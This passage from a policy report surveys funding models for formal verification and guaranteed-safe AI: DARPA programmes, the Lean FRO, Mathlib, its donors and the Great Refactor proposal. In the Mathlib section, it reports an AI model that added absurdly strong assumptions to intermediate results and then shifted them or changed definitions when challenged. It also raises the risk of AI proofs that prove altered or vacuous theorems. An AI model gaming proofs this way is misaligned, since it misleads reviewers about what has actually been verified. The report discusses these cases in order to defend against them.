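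A sensible programme would do as HACMS did, and put its effort into the code that security depended on and isolate the rest, rather than try to prove everything in the million lines. Weaker tools can check the remainder. Facebook's Infer, for example, processes millions of lines of code but rules out only a couple of common kinds of error. AI is also reducing the work needed for proofs, which may matter more than any of these corrections.

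The assumptions behind a proof need checking as well. In 2011 John Regehr's group tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. After about six processor-years of testing, the group had found none of the errors in CompCert's verified middle section that it had found in the middle section of every other compiler.

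### How DARPA manages research

DARPA hires its programme managers for a few years at a time, so each has limited time to start something and show results. Like an ARIA programme director, a manager chooses a goal and builds a portfolio of teams to reach it. HACMS went through three managers, Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards, without losing its direction. The fixed phases probably helped, because a new manager inherited a deadline for the teams to hand working vehicles to the Red Team.

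A programme on guaranteed-safe AI should copy this model's independent testing most closely. At the end of every phase, the Red Team tried to break into the vehicle and also checked whether it could still do its job, so a team could not pass with a quadcopter that was secure only because it would not fly. The same two checks would suit a certified grid controller, which could otherwise meet its specification by cutting off too many customers.

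DARPA also brings in a likely user from the beginning. Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding of the helicopter, using the researchers' methods and components. This suggests that a few specialists can equip a much larger number of ordinary engineers to do such work, which is encouraging for a field short of experts.

Fisher and colleagues write that seL4 and CompCert were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS, because they had already shown that people could verify software of practical size. DARPA did not have to pay for that discovery. Certified AI control of a complex physical system has no comparable precedent, so a crash programme that promised a working demonstration in 18 months would take a much bigger risk than DARPA did.

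### Adding AI to verification

DARPA's newer programmes try to make this kind of work less dependent on experts.

| Programme | Aim | A known award | Tests or timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVERS (announced 2023) | Proof tools for ordinary engineers | $6m to BAE Systems | Phases on defence systems |
| TRACTOR (announced 2024) | Automatic translation of C into Rust | $5m to a team from four universities | Tests by MIT Lincoln Laboratory |
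| expMath (opened to proposals 2025) | AI that speeds up pure mathematics | Up to $5m to UCLA | 36 months, with evaluations every six months |
| MATHBAC (opened to proposals 2026) | Mathematics of communication between AI agents | – | 34 months in two phases |

A dash marks a missing figure.

Engineers have to rewrite existing proofs whenever the code or its specification changes, as ASDNews' *BAE to Aid Secure DoD Software Development* (2024) explains. The seL4 team knew this problem well, and PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) addresses it. DARPA (2023) wants tools that guide software engineers towards easily proved designs and reduce the work of repairing proofs afterwards.

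One PROVERS team, led by Collins Aerospace, is building on seL4 and Rust. Its members include Proofcraft, Carnegie Mellon University and the Trustworthy Systems group, which developed seL4. DARPA has paired the teams that build tools with teams that supply a defence system to try them on. This gives the toolmakers a real user, but it can also exclude good researchers who lack security clearances. DARPA told applicants in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) that toolmakers paired with a classified system in the second phase would need clearances already in place. Many of the best researchers in this field are not American and would struggle to get a clearance.

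TRACTOR, or Translating All C to Rust, relies less on proof but could reach much more software. C lets a program read or write memory it should not, and attackers exploit these errors. The Rust compiler rejects most such programs before they run. Memory errors account for up to 70 per cent of serious vulnerabilities in real software, according to *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026). The problem is particularly important to the American military because its long-lived systems depend disproportionately on languages like C (DARPA, 2024).

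A translator could copy C almost line by line into Rust marked "unsafe", but this would gain very little. DARPA wants code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write, and its teams combine language models with conventional program analysis to produce it. The $5 million award described in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) went to Wisconsin–Madison, Berkeley, Edinburgh and Illinois. At Intel, Arvinte and Cornelius are working on large-scale tests of whether the translated program behaves like the original. Such tests can miss differences, so a translated program may be free of memory errors and still do something its owner did not want. The proposed Great Refactor would translate old code on a larger scale.

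Dan Wallach, who manages TRACTOR, thinks rewriting all this code by hand is too expensive. In his 2026 keynote slides, he predicts that open-source projects and defence contractors would eagerly use a good automatic translator. They would probably try one, but a program's maintainers will also want to understand the new code before they rely on it.

The third programme, expMath (Exponentiating Mathematics), is closest to the automated provers that guaranteed-safe AI needs. DARPA argues in its official summary that mathematics advances slowly partly because people must break problems into useful smaller results by hand, which AI might do faster. DARPA chose 13 teams for the programme's first group, according to NYU VIDA Center's announcement (2026). Two proof start-ups, Harmonic and Axiom, gave talks for the programme, so the academic teams at least know what companies are building.

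The contract database HigherGov lists the award to the University of California, Los Angeles, as worth up to $5,046,736 over three years, with an estimated eight full-time staff, or about $210,000 per person per year. If all 13 teams received the same amount, expMath would cost about $66 million, not far below ARIA's whole programme. But when an applicant asked about uses in science, engineering and software, DARPA (2025) replied that the programme focuses on pure mathematics. Better provers would still help with verification, but somebody else would have to supply the definitions needed to describe a power grid or a disease.

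MATHBAC (Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication), the newest DARPA programme in the table, has little to do with proof despite its name. DARPA's call for proposals (2026) gave an estimated start date of 15 September, so it is too early to expect results.

None of the other three programmes has a publicly known result as striking as the helicopter flight. This is unsurprising for expMath, whose 36 months began only in January 2026. TRACTOR at least has a good way to show progress, because MIT Lincoln Laboratory publishes the programme's benchmarks and milestone projects, so outsiders can see what the translators get wrong.

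### How far HACMS spread

In the last phase of HACMS, researchers studied whether the same methods would work on ground robots, self-driving military trucks, ship control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report, and some included a small working demonstration. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) lists autonomous trucks and a ground robot among the vehicles to which engineers applied the technology. By the time *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* appeared, other users had adopted seL4 in aerospace and as a platform for internet-connected devices. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that Congress was interested enough to order the Defense Department to study the HACMS tools.

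Fisher and colleagues had hoped that military buyers would start requiring proofs of correctness, which would give contractors a reason to learn the methods and later use them in products such as insulin pumps. This has happened slowly at best. Seven years after the helicopter flight, Cofer (2024), in *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, still lists the adoption of formal methods by defence companies as an objective of PROVERS. According to the project's abstract, large internet companies already use these methods successfully, but barriers remain in defence.

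This is partly because contractors sell what their customers ask for, and a successful demonstration doesn't add a requirement for proof to a contract. Upkeep is the other obstacle, and the seL4 team's records show that the effort it takes can vary widely.

| Change to seL4 | Time to re-prove |
|---|---|
| A small local optimisation that took one day to write | 2 to 3 days |
| A simple new system call that took one day to design and write | Less than a quarter of a month |
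| Large new features, adding 37 per cent to the prototype's code | 1.5 to 2 years |
| A basic change affecting less than 5 per cent of the code | About 1 year |

The times are for one person. The last change took so long because it broke assumptions throughout the proof, which was hard to predict from the change's small size. A company that has just paid for a proof would be reluctant to promise its customers new features when even a small change could unexpectedly require that much work on the proof.

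DARPA is good at setting deadlines and hard tests, but a programme that ends after a few years cannot fund decades of proof maintenance. The same researchers have often moved from one DARPA project to the next. The Trustworthy Systems group, for example, worked on SMACCM, the aircraft part of HACMS, then on CASE, and now on PROVERS. This has kept much of the expertise together, but researchers have to propose something new for each project, and routine maintenance is hard to present that way. A crash programme could add a separate maintenance contract to every award, which would start when the research ends and pay for repairs even if they don't lead to a paper.

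It would also need to choose its own targets. DARPA paid for a helicopter that enemies cannot hijack, and civilians can use the same kernel because its developers released it openly. But a defence agency has much less reason to spend years modelling a hospital, or to publish a detailed model of the electricity grid.

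## The open Lean ecosystem: the Lean FRO, Mathlib and their donors

The seL4 team had to build many of its own proof tools and libraries. The main economic argument for Lean is that verification would stay expensive if every team had to do the same. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 and made it open source, so anyone can use its tools and build on other people's proofs. A small non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), now develops the language. A community of mathematicians and programmers builds Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics.

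### What Lean checks

Lean's trusted kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, according to de Moura's *The State of Lean* (2026). That is far more than the few hundred lines Dalrymple and colleagues expected a proof checker to have, but much less than the rest of Lean. A mistake outside the kernel may keep users from finding a proof, but it should not make the kernel accept an invalid one.

De Moura (2026) gives an example from software in *Lean*, a talk at the University of Washington. A general-purpose AI translated zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. With shorter names, the theorem is:

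```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The first line introduces any sequence of bytes and compression level, the second limits the data to just under 1.1 billion bytes, and the third contains the claim. The kernel confirms that every step of the proof follows from the definitions of `compress` and `decompress`, so the result covers far more files than anyone could test.

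Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, though they would compress nothing. The theorem also doesn't imply that other zlib programs can read the compressed file. The AI's version also passed a test suite, which may cover some of what the theorem leaves out. Lean's kernel does not check the compiler that turns the program into machine code.

Lean can export a proof so that a different program can check it. De Moura argues that if several independently written kernels accept a proof, they are very unlikely to have all done so because of a bug. If each of $n$ kernels would accept a particular false proof with probability $p$, and their errors were independent, all of them would accept it with probability $p^n$. With two kernels and a $p$ of one in a thousand, that is one in a million. The true figure is probably higher, because programmers who work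 from the same description of Lean's logic can make the same mistake. But a second kernel costs little, and the bugs that OpenAI's models helped to find in 2026 are a good reason to use one.

Another tool, Comparator, checks whether a submitted proof establishes exactly the requested theorem, using only permitted assumptions. This matters when an AI writes the proof, because proving an altered theorem may be easier than proving the original.

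People rarely write out every step for the kernel, and instead use tactics, which are commands that search for part of a proof and pass the result to the kernel. De Moura compares one recent tactic, `grind`, to a whiteboard on which several specialised solvers write the equations and inequalities they have derived, until the desired result follows. `grind` does badly on problems that split into thousands or millions of cases. When such a problem is about fixed-length binary numbers, `bv_decide` can turn it into a logic problem, give it to a conventional solver and check the answer. It solves 96 per cent of a standard set of problems about these numbers, against 99 per cent for the best solver.

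AI provers use the same commands. In a second talk, also called *The State of Lean* (2026), de Moura shows steps from proofs by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, and the steps are ordinary Lean tactics. A better tactic therefore helps every company's prover and everyone who writes proofs by hand.

Mathlib plays a similar role for definitions. Lean's website describes it as more than a million lines covering algebra, analysis, topology, probability and some computer science. A team that wanted to prove the microgrid controller stable in Lean would not have to define matrices or limits itself. The library also determines what AI provers can attempt, since nobody can state a theorem about undefined objects.

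### Twenty people and a deadline

For several years, only de Moura and a graduate student, Sebastian Ullrich, added code to Lean. In 2021 Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up focused research organizations (FROs), asked whether they wanted to turn the project into one. De Moura and Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in July 2023. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, de Moura explains that the growing number of users expected a finished product, whereas he and Ullrich had been doing research and writing papers. He says of the donations, "Without this money, it would be impossible to run."

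By January 2026 the FRO had 20 members and had published 25 releases and merged more than 7,500 changes into Lean's main repository since its launch. De Moura says it must support itself by August 2028, when it is due to become the Lean Foundation. The Simons Foundation compares the planned foundation with those behind the Rust programming language and the Linux operating system.

The Lean FRO's parent, Convergent Research, does not report the FRO's spending separately in its tax filings. ProPublica's *Convergent Research Inc* shows that Convergent spent $30.2 million in 2023 and $47.5 million in 2024, but these totals cover all its projects, including some in biology and neurotechnology.

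The Lean FRO probably spends between $4 million and $7 million a year, at most about a seventh of what Convergent spent in 2024. This rough estimate is based partly on a donation that de Moura describes, which gave $5 million to a three-year project with a team of five to make Lean easier to use, or about $333,000 per person per year. Twenty people would cost $6.7 million a year at that rate, or $4 million at $200,000 each.

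The Lean FRO used to publish a plan for each year, but its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 covers only six months because the staff think their field now changes too quickly for them to commit to anything longer. They have decided not to build a debugger, although users keep asking for one, because AI agents are already good at finding and fixing bugs. Instead, they are finishing a tool that lets AI agents work with Lean.

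The plan also includes a command that rechecks a project with either the official kernel or every kernel that comes with Lean. The staff are also improving a program that breaks a claim about code into smaller mathematical claims for tactics or AI to prove. A funder who required a fixed list of features for five years would have paid for the debugger. Funders would do better to pay for a team and let it revise the list.

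### The donors, and the companies that use Lean

The largest known gift is the $20 million that Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave Carnegie Mellon University in 2021 for a centre focused on Lean and led by Professor Jeremy Avigad. Simons Foundation International later gave $5 million to help start the Lean FRO.

In July 2025 Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $5 million to the Lean FRO and $5 million to Mathlib (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*). Mathlib's share went through a new Mathlib Initiative at Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that designs and runs research funds. Renaissance also manages the AI for Math Fund, whose founding donor is XTX Markets. The fund started with $9.2 million and offered grants of up to $1 million for up to two years (Low 2024, *Renaissance Philanthropy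 and XTX Markets Launch $9 million AI for Mathematics Fund*). By September 2025 it had reached $18 million, and 14 of its projects featured Lean.

Harmonic, a start-up whose AI uses Lean to verify its answers, announced a smaller gift in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*.

| Donor or fund | Recipient | Known amount |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Hoskinson, 2021 | Carnegie Mellon University | $20m |
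| Simons Foundation International | Lean FRO | $5m |
| Alex Gerko, 2025 | Lean FRO | $5m |
| Alex Gerko, 2025 | Mathlib Initiative | $5m |
| AI for Math Fund, by 2025 | Research projects, 14 featuring Lean | $18m |
| Harmonic, 2026 | Lean FRO | $0.3m |
| Amazon, 2026 | Lean FRO | – |
| Total of known amounts | | $53.3m |

A dash marks a missing figure.

The total includes some research that does not use Lean and leaves out several gifts to the FRO. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Richard Merkin Foundation have supported the FRO from the beginning, and XTX Markets announced further support in September 2026. Amazon's gift in July 2026 was the largest in the FRO's history, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, so it was presumably more than $5 million.

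Only $10.3 million of the known philanthropic money in the table went to the Lean FRO itself, which maintains the Lean language. The FRO's *About* page records that Pramaana Labs, a start-up that sells verification based on Lean, announced $27 million from Khosla Ventures in June 2026. That is more than two and a half times the known gifts to the FRO, and about half of all the known philanthropic money in the table.

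Investors in Pramaana can hope to get their money back, while a donor to the FRO pays for something that competitors can also use. Harmonic's $300,000 would employ one FRO engineer for about a year. Harmonic was generous to give money it had no obligation to give, but Lean could not survive on gifts of that size unless many more companies made them.

Amazon had a stronger commercial reason to give. Its engineers use Lean to verify Cedar, the language its customers use to write access rules, and to prove results about the compiler for its AI chips. Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, told Computer Weekly that every proof and tool that others add makes Amazon's next verification project easier. He also thinks customers will trust a proof more if they can inspect the tools behind it. These benefits explain why Amazon would pay to keep Lean outside the company. Amazon's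 support also suggests that industry will fund shared tools once they are part of a product, which may be too late for tools that a safety programme needs but no company sells yet.

### A library for software

Mathlib contains much of what is needed to prove theorems about matrices, but proving theorems about software requires other definitions. To prove that a program never sends a password over the network, a researcher needs a mathematical account of the programming language and of what happens at each step when the program runs, which computer scientists call an operational semantics. If two teams define the same language slightly differently, they cannot simply combine their theorems.

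*CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a library meant to do for computer science what Mathlib has done for mathematics. The paper calls Lean's stock of computer science still "quite limited". The team includes people from the Lean FRO, several universities and other organisations, including Amazon and Google DeepMind. These two companies are among the largest users of formal proof, and both can use the library they are helping to build.

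CSLib is meant to include models of computation, methods for reasoning about code, a collection of verified algorithms, and training data for AI. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026) presents the first shared parts, which include automation to speed up further work and a common treatment of operational semantics. In November 2025, Grundy invited people working on CSLib to apply for Amazon's research awards (*Grants*, 2025).

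Guaranteed-safe AI needs this library more than most of pure mathematics. The gatekeeper, the proof checker and the connection to whatever machine the AI controls are all software, and all of them have to work for the guarantee to hold. The seL4 team built its libraries for a different proof assistant, Isabelle, so Lean users cannot simply import them.

Researchers also need to connect the mathematics to the program people run. For Cedar, Amazon's engineers prove properties of a model written in Lean, then test whether their production code, written in Rust, behaves like the model. If the tests miss a difference, the proof is still correct but doesn't apply to the code in that case. Aeneas narrows this gap by translating Rust code into Lean, and Microsoft has used it to verify production cryptography. If DARPA's TRACTOR teams manage to turn old C programs into good Rust, those programs may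 also become easier to prove correct.

### More proofs than people can review

Experienced maintainers review each pull request, or proposed change, to Mathlib before they merge it. Lean already guarantees that the proof is valid, so the reviewers consider whether the definitions are general enough, whether the material duplicates something else, and whether later contributors will be able to use it. *MathlibPR* (2026) uses past review decisions to test whether AI can tell which valid contributions are ready to merge.

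AI can now produce proofs much faster than people can read them. In July 2026 somebody submitted a proof of 1.2 million lines to Lean Eval, a public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems. A reviewer who read 500 lines a day for 220 days a year would need almost 11 years to finish it.

It is harder to say how much AI has slowed Mathlib down. *Lean Pool* (2026) attributes the library's only linear growth to strict human review, but the paper presents an alternative archive run by AI agents, and by its own account AI wrote nearly all of it. The blog post *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* describes a growing number of open pull requests, but its author notes that he or she could not find figures for the trend. Maintainers do report more spam.

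Kevin Buzzard leads a project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In February 2026 he asked the Lean community what would go wrong if somebody copied Mathlib, let AI add badly written proofs to the copy, and paid AI to maintain it. He said in *sloplib* (Buzzard, 2026) that he was not recommending this but could not find a coherent argument against it. His own work needed many results about elliptic curves, and progress was slow. AI was solving open problems that could be stated using Mathlib's existing definitions, but much of modern number theory was still out of reach because Mathlib lacked the necessary definitions.

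Other members of the community gave him several arguments. Joseph Myers suspected that machine-written mathematics would be too long at every level, because each bad theorem would lead to several redundant versions of the next. If every level were ten times too long, a theory three levels deep would be a thousand times too long. Matthew Ballard said that huge proofs also made AI agents work worse, by using up the limited amount of text they can handle at once. Bryan Wang expected companies to keep private copies instead of sharing one if a famous result seemed close.

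Shreyas Srinivas described spending less than three hours getting an OpenAI model to formalise a well-known theorem that computers in a network cannot always reach agreement. The model set up sensible definitions but later got stuck and started adding absurdly strong assumptions to the intermediate results. When he objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions.

This was one short attempt with a model that is now old. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, the goal of Buzzard's project, so it would be unwise to rely on AI getting stuck. But a safety programme has to guard against what Srinivas saw. Suppose an AI proves a grid controller safe under every disturbance in a permitted set, but defines the set in a way that makes it empty. The kernel would accept the proof, but the proof would guarantee nothing about any real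 disturbance.

This is a good reason for reviewers to let the kernel check the proofs and spend their time on definitions and theorem statements. Buzzard accepts that people must verify important definitions, though he doesn't expect this to take much time. Chris Henson disagreed in the same discussion, because he already spends considerable effort comparing AI-written definitions with the originals. He mostly reviews computer science, and thought that might explain the difference.

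Henson's experience is probably the better guide for safety work. Every specialist knows the definition of an elliptic curve, so checking a formal version mostly means comparing the two. No textbook defines an acceptable power cut or a harmful instruction to a laboratory robot, so reviewers would have to decide what those terms should mean.

Two Lean developers, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, had already drafted rules for a library in which people would not review the proofs. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* reproduces their proposal, called "merely-true". Software would merge any contribution that passed automatic checks and came from an identifiable person or organisation. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the maintainers would delete every file that no longer worked and hope that AI agents would repair it. Morrison said in February 2026 that they had never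 launched it.

The Lean FRO has since started projects in which people still set the goals. Tau Ceti is a library of AI-written mathematics. Mathematicians choose what it should cover in its roadmap, and AI reviewers judge each contribution against published criteria. For Hex, a family of algebra libraries, FRO staff write the specifications, and AI agents write both the programs and the proofs. Palomar is a public register of results that Lean has checked. Each entry shows the exact statement, the libraries it depends on and the reviewers' comments, so readers can examine what a result means without reading its proof.

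Wrenna Robson argued in the discussion that Buzzard started that Mathlib's proofs should also be well engineered, with theorems that other people can build on. She is right about a library that people expect to extend for decades. The seL4 team needed about a year to repair its proof after one small but basic change, and tangled machine-written proofs might take even longer to repair, unless AI became good enough to redo them easily. Good engineering matters less for a certificate that covers one version of one controller, because its owner can keep it with the version of Lean that checked it and ask an AI for a new proof when the controller changes.

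A programme could therefore pay for careful human review of shared definitions and specifications, and accept ugly proofs almost everywhere else. Myers suggested that AI could also take over the more mechanical parts of Mathlib's own reviews. At $250,000 each, 20 full-time reviewers would cost $5 million a year, which is as much as Gerko's whole gift to Mathlib but not much for a crash programme. Finding 20 people with enough judgement would be harder than paying them, especially since many of those who have it already review Mathlib's pull requests.

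### Speed, talent and incentives

The Lean FRO has shown that it can use new funding quickly. Gerko announced his gift in July 2025, and by January 2026 de Moura had reported that the new team of five was hired. Doubling the whole organisation in the same time would be riskier, because experienced staff would have to train newcomers while maintaining software that many companies now rely on. An extra $2 million to $3 million in the first year, rising later, would be easier to spend well than $20 million at once.

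The Lean FRO also has good access to talent. It recruits many of its staff from Lean's users around the world, so it can see their work before hiring them. Its staff don't need the security clearances that DARPA may require, and more than 50 university courses have used Lean. But the start-ups want the same people and have far more money. Lean FRO staff may accept lower salaries because everyone can use what they make, but a funder should not assume they will do so indefinitely.

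The FRO's incentives suit proof tools and libraries unusually well. Because its work is free, it succeeds when other people use it, including people who compete with each other. The main danger is that it will come to depend on a few large donors. De Moura works for Amazon, now the FRO's biggest donor, and the FRO's website has listed him as one of three directors and people from Amazon and Google as advisers. So far the companies want much the same things as a safety programme, such as reliable checking and tools for verifying software. They would have less reason to pay for mathematics that describes physical systems, so a safety funder would probably have to pay for that separately.

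A more pressing problem is that the FRO will have to support itself from August 2028, when a five-year safety programme that started in 2027 would be only a year or so old. The programme could promise the new foundation $6 million a year for ten years, or $60 million in total. An endowment that paid out the same amount indefinitely, at 4 per cent a year, would need $150 million. The ten-year promise looks better value while nobody knows how many engineers Lean will need once AI does more of the programming, and it would leave companies some reason to contribute.

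### World models and safety specifications

Lean does not supply world models or agreed safety specifications. It could check the inequality that makes the microgrid controller stable, but engineers would still have to measure the generators and turbines to fill in the matrices $A$ and $B$. A regulator or grid operator would have to decide that 59.5 Hz was an acceptable minimum frequency.

More libraries will only partly solve this. In June 2026 Lean users launched StatLib for mathematical statistics, and the start-up Axiom announced EconLib for economic theory. Such libraries can define a market equilibrium or a statistical test, but checking whether a real market behaves as the theory predicts requires collecting data.

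*Asking the Right Question* (2026) is more hopeful about specifications. It argues that writing them depends on intent and taste, but sees no reason in principle why feelings, values or relationships could not be formalised in a rich enough language. Even if that is true, people who disagree about values would still have to choose which version to use.

Amazon has already met a simpler form of this problem. It uses Lean to prove the correctness of a policy language that keeps customers' AI agents within set limits. Cook told Computer Weekly that the scariest failures are silent ones, in which a gap in the policy authorises an agent to do something its designers never intended. He said formal verification eliminates this risk. But it can do so only for requirements somebody has written down, such as a rule that no agent may read another customer's data.

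## Purpose-built non-profits: the Great Refactor proposal and LawZero

The Lean FRO took over a language that many people already used, but a funder can also set up a non-profit for work that has hardly begun. The Great Refactor, a 2025 proposal, would translate 100 million lines of old software into a safer programming language for about $100 million. LawZero, a laboratory in Montreal, is building an AI that would judge whether other AIs' actions are dangerous. In September 2026, two governments promised LawZero roughly $200 million.

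### How a focused research organization works

Focused research organizations are temporary by design. The Lean FRO has 20 people and a five-year term, and the Great Refactor would employ 43 people, also for five years.

An FRO differs from a university grant mainly in having a full-time team. Professors have to teach and raise money, and their doctoral students need publishable results before they leave. Few of them can spend two years on test suites, documentation and other people's bug reports. Companies do this work well, but mostly for things they expect to sell. An FRO can pay engineers to do it for the public benefit, at salaries that university pay scales rarely allow.

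When an FRO's funding ends, the staff can start a company if customers want the product. If many organisations depend on it, a permanent foundation can take over, as de Moura plans for Lean in 2028. If the approach has failed, the FRO can close, which is much easier than closing an institute with permanent staff. But good engineers will look for their next job well before the money runs out, so a funder who wants the work to continue should settle the successor's budget at least a year ahead.

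Most FROs have depended on philanthropists, but the US government has started to take an interest. In December 2025 the National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, an initiative for independent organisations working on technical problems that, according to NSF, university and industry labs "cannot easily solve on their own". *NSF Tech Labs Will Fund Research Teams Up to $50 Million* (Almeida, 2026) puts the awards at $10 million to $50 million a year for at least four years. NSF would pay as teams reached agreed milestones, with less paperwork than an ordinary grant.

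Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had proposed something even larger a few months earlier. The American Institute of Physics reports that he wanted 25 "X-Labs", each with $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. The total would be $1.75 billion to $8.75 billion.

NSF told AIP that it would invite applications in spring 2026 and choose teams by the end of June. In April, Almeida said the agency was still preparing to launch, which left little time for a competition of this size. A safety programme would be unwise to rely on Tech Labs funding. The initiative may also suit only some of the work, since its teams are supposed to produce what NJIT, a university in New Jersey, calls "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment". A proof-writing tool might qualify, but a free library of definitions probably would not.

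### The Great Refactor

*The Great Refactor*, a proposal by Bradley and Sastry that the Institute for Progress published in August 2025, describes an FRO in enough detail for readers to check its figures. The FRO would find widely used open-source libraries with few maintainers, use AI to translate them from C and C++ into Rust, and finish 100 million lines before 2030. Dnsmasq is the sort of program Bradley and Sastry have in mind. It came with most versions of Linux and many home routers, but it had one main maintainer in 2017, when a memory error in it let attackers run their own code on other people's devices.

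DARPA's TRACTOR programme pays for research on better translation methods. Bradley and Sastry would mostly use existing methods that work, and put more effort into persuading people to adopt the new libraries.

| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 43 staff, including benefits and taxes | $69.9m |
| Grants to open-source maintainers | $10m |
| Rent, insurance, legal work and other overheads | $8.25m |
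| AI services | $5m |
| Outside attackers and rewards for finding bugs | $5m |
| Total | $98.15m |

The staff would cost an average of $325,000 per person a year, close to the figure for the Lean FRO's new team. Five AI engineers would earn $350,000 to $500,000 before benefits, and the 15 Rust engineers who validate the translations would earn $200,000.

The proposal's summary calls for the US government to provide the full $100 million. The detailed recommendations call for only $50 million to $75 million of public money, with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon paying 30 to 40 per cent of the total. On a budget of $98 million, the companies would pay $29 million to $39 million and the government $59 million to $69 million. The companies would therefore have to pay at least $6 million a year, more than Gerko's whole gift to the Lean FRO. They have good reasons to contribute because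 they use these libraries, but each would also benefit if only the others paid.

Bradley and Sastry considered a further DARPA project, a new team inside the government, and a federally funded research centre run by a non-profit. They chose an FRO because its independence could attract better people, and because it could accept private money and change direction as AI improved. Flexibility is the weakest of these reasons, because a government agency can also be flexible. ARIA, for example, dropped its £18 million machine-learning call after only a few conversations. Independence matters more, partly because the staff would not need security clearances. But Bradley and Sastry weaken this advantage by asking for an advisory board with members from the National Security Agency and the Defense Department. Some maintainers would hesitate to replace their encryption code with a version from an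 organisation that the NSA advises.

#### Who would read 100 million lines?

Bradley and Sastry believe that AI now translates code faster than people can review it, but their budget doesn't fully reflect this. If the 15 Rust engineers worked 220 days a year for five years, each would have to approve about 6,000 lines a day to meet the target. At a more careful 500 lines a day, they would get through about 8 million lines, or 8 per cent of the target. An FRO that started in January 2027 would have only three years left, and its engineers would each need to approve about 10,000 lines a day.

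The AI budget looks adequate by comparison, although it is only $1 million a year, or 5 cents a line. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If a million tokens cost $10, the FRO could spend 5,000 tokens on each line, enough for many attempts at translation plus automated review of the results.

Automated comparisons of the old and new versions, like those that Arvinte and Cornelius are developing for TRACTOR, would therefore have to do most of the checking. Bradley and Sastry also hope to use language models as checkers, since they are often better at criticising an answer than at producing one. Neither method proves that the two versions are equivalent. Both would work best on libraries with thorough test suites, which Bradley and Sastry sensibly make one of their criteria for choosing targets, though a library with one overworked maintainer is less likely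 to have such tests.

#### The $2 billion estimate

The main economic argument for the project is that it would save about $2 billion. Bradley and Sastry assume that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of security flaws, that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, and that 70 per cent of flaws come from memory errors. The saving $S$, in dollars, is then

$$S = L \times d \times 0.7 \times (0.005 \times 4{,}800{,}000 + 3{,}000)$$

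where $L$ is the number of lines and $d$ is the number of security flaws per line. The part in brackets comes to $27,000 for each memory flaw, of which $24,000 is the expected cost of attacks.

The listed assumptions don't include $d$, but the $2 billion saving implies it. To save that much at $27,000 per flaw, the FRO would have to remove about 74,000 memory flaws. The code would have to contain about 106,000 security flaws of all kinds, or roughly one in every 1,000 lines. The saving is proportional to that density.

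| Security flaws per million lines | Saving from 100 million lines |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | $19bn |
| 1,000 | $1.9bn |
| 100 | $190m |
| 52 | $98m, the cost of the project |
| 10 | $19m |

The project would still break even at about one flaw in 19,000 lines, so there is a lot of room for error. But if the flaw density were a tenth of the implied figure and only half of users switched to the new libraries, the saving would be about $95 million, slightly less than the cost. Bradley and Sastry admit that adoption is a problem, since many organisations are slow to install even ordinary security updates.

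They also point out that Android reduced memory errors from 76 per cent of its vulnerabilities to 24 per cent in six years. This is good evidence for memory-safe languages but weaker evidence for translating old code, because Google achieved it mainly by writing new code in those languages. People have probably already fixed many of the worst flaws in code that has been in use for a decade.

On the other hand, an average of $4.8 million may be much too low for the most popular libraries, where one flaw can expose thousands of organisations. Heartbleed, a memory error discovered in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, affected at least half a million servers and cost an estimated $500 million or more. Preventing another Heartbleed would pay for the FRO five times over. The benefit therefore depends much more on choosing the right libraries than on reaching 100 million lines. A funder could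 start with the most exposed 5 million lines, which the 15 engineers could read in about three years, and then decide whether to continue.

#### Memory safety and proof

Memory safety is a much weaker property than the correctness the seL4 team proved. A Rust program that checks passwords could accept every password and still be memory-safe. The Log4j flaw of 2021, which exposed US government networks, was in a library written in Java, a language that already prevents most memory errors.

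The Great Refactor would cost about $1 a line, while the seL4 team estimated $127 a line for a second verified kernel. At the seL4 rate, proving 100 million lines correct would cost $12.7 billion. Bradley and Sastry see the Rust versions as a starting point for later proofs, and they allocate just under 5 per cent of the spending to three formal-verification experts.

The project's main use for guaranteed-safe AI would be to protect the computers that run a gatekeeper. It would not produce a world model or a safety specification, and it would need few of the scarce specialists who can write them.

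The Institute for Progress still lists the Great Refactor among projects that "need people to build them", so the full FRO has probably not found funders.

### LawZero and its Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched LawZero in June 2025. It started with 15 staff and $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). It looks like a permanent laboratory, unlike an FRO, and has plans to keep growing.

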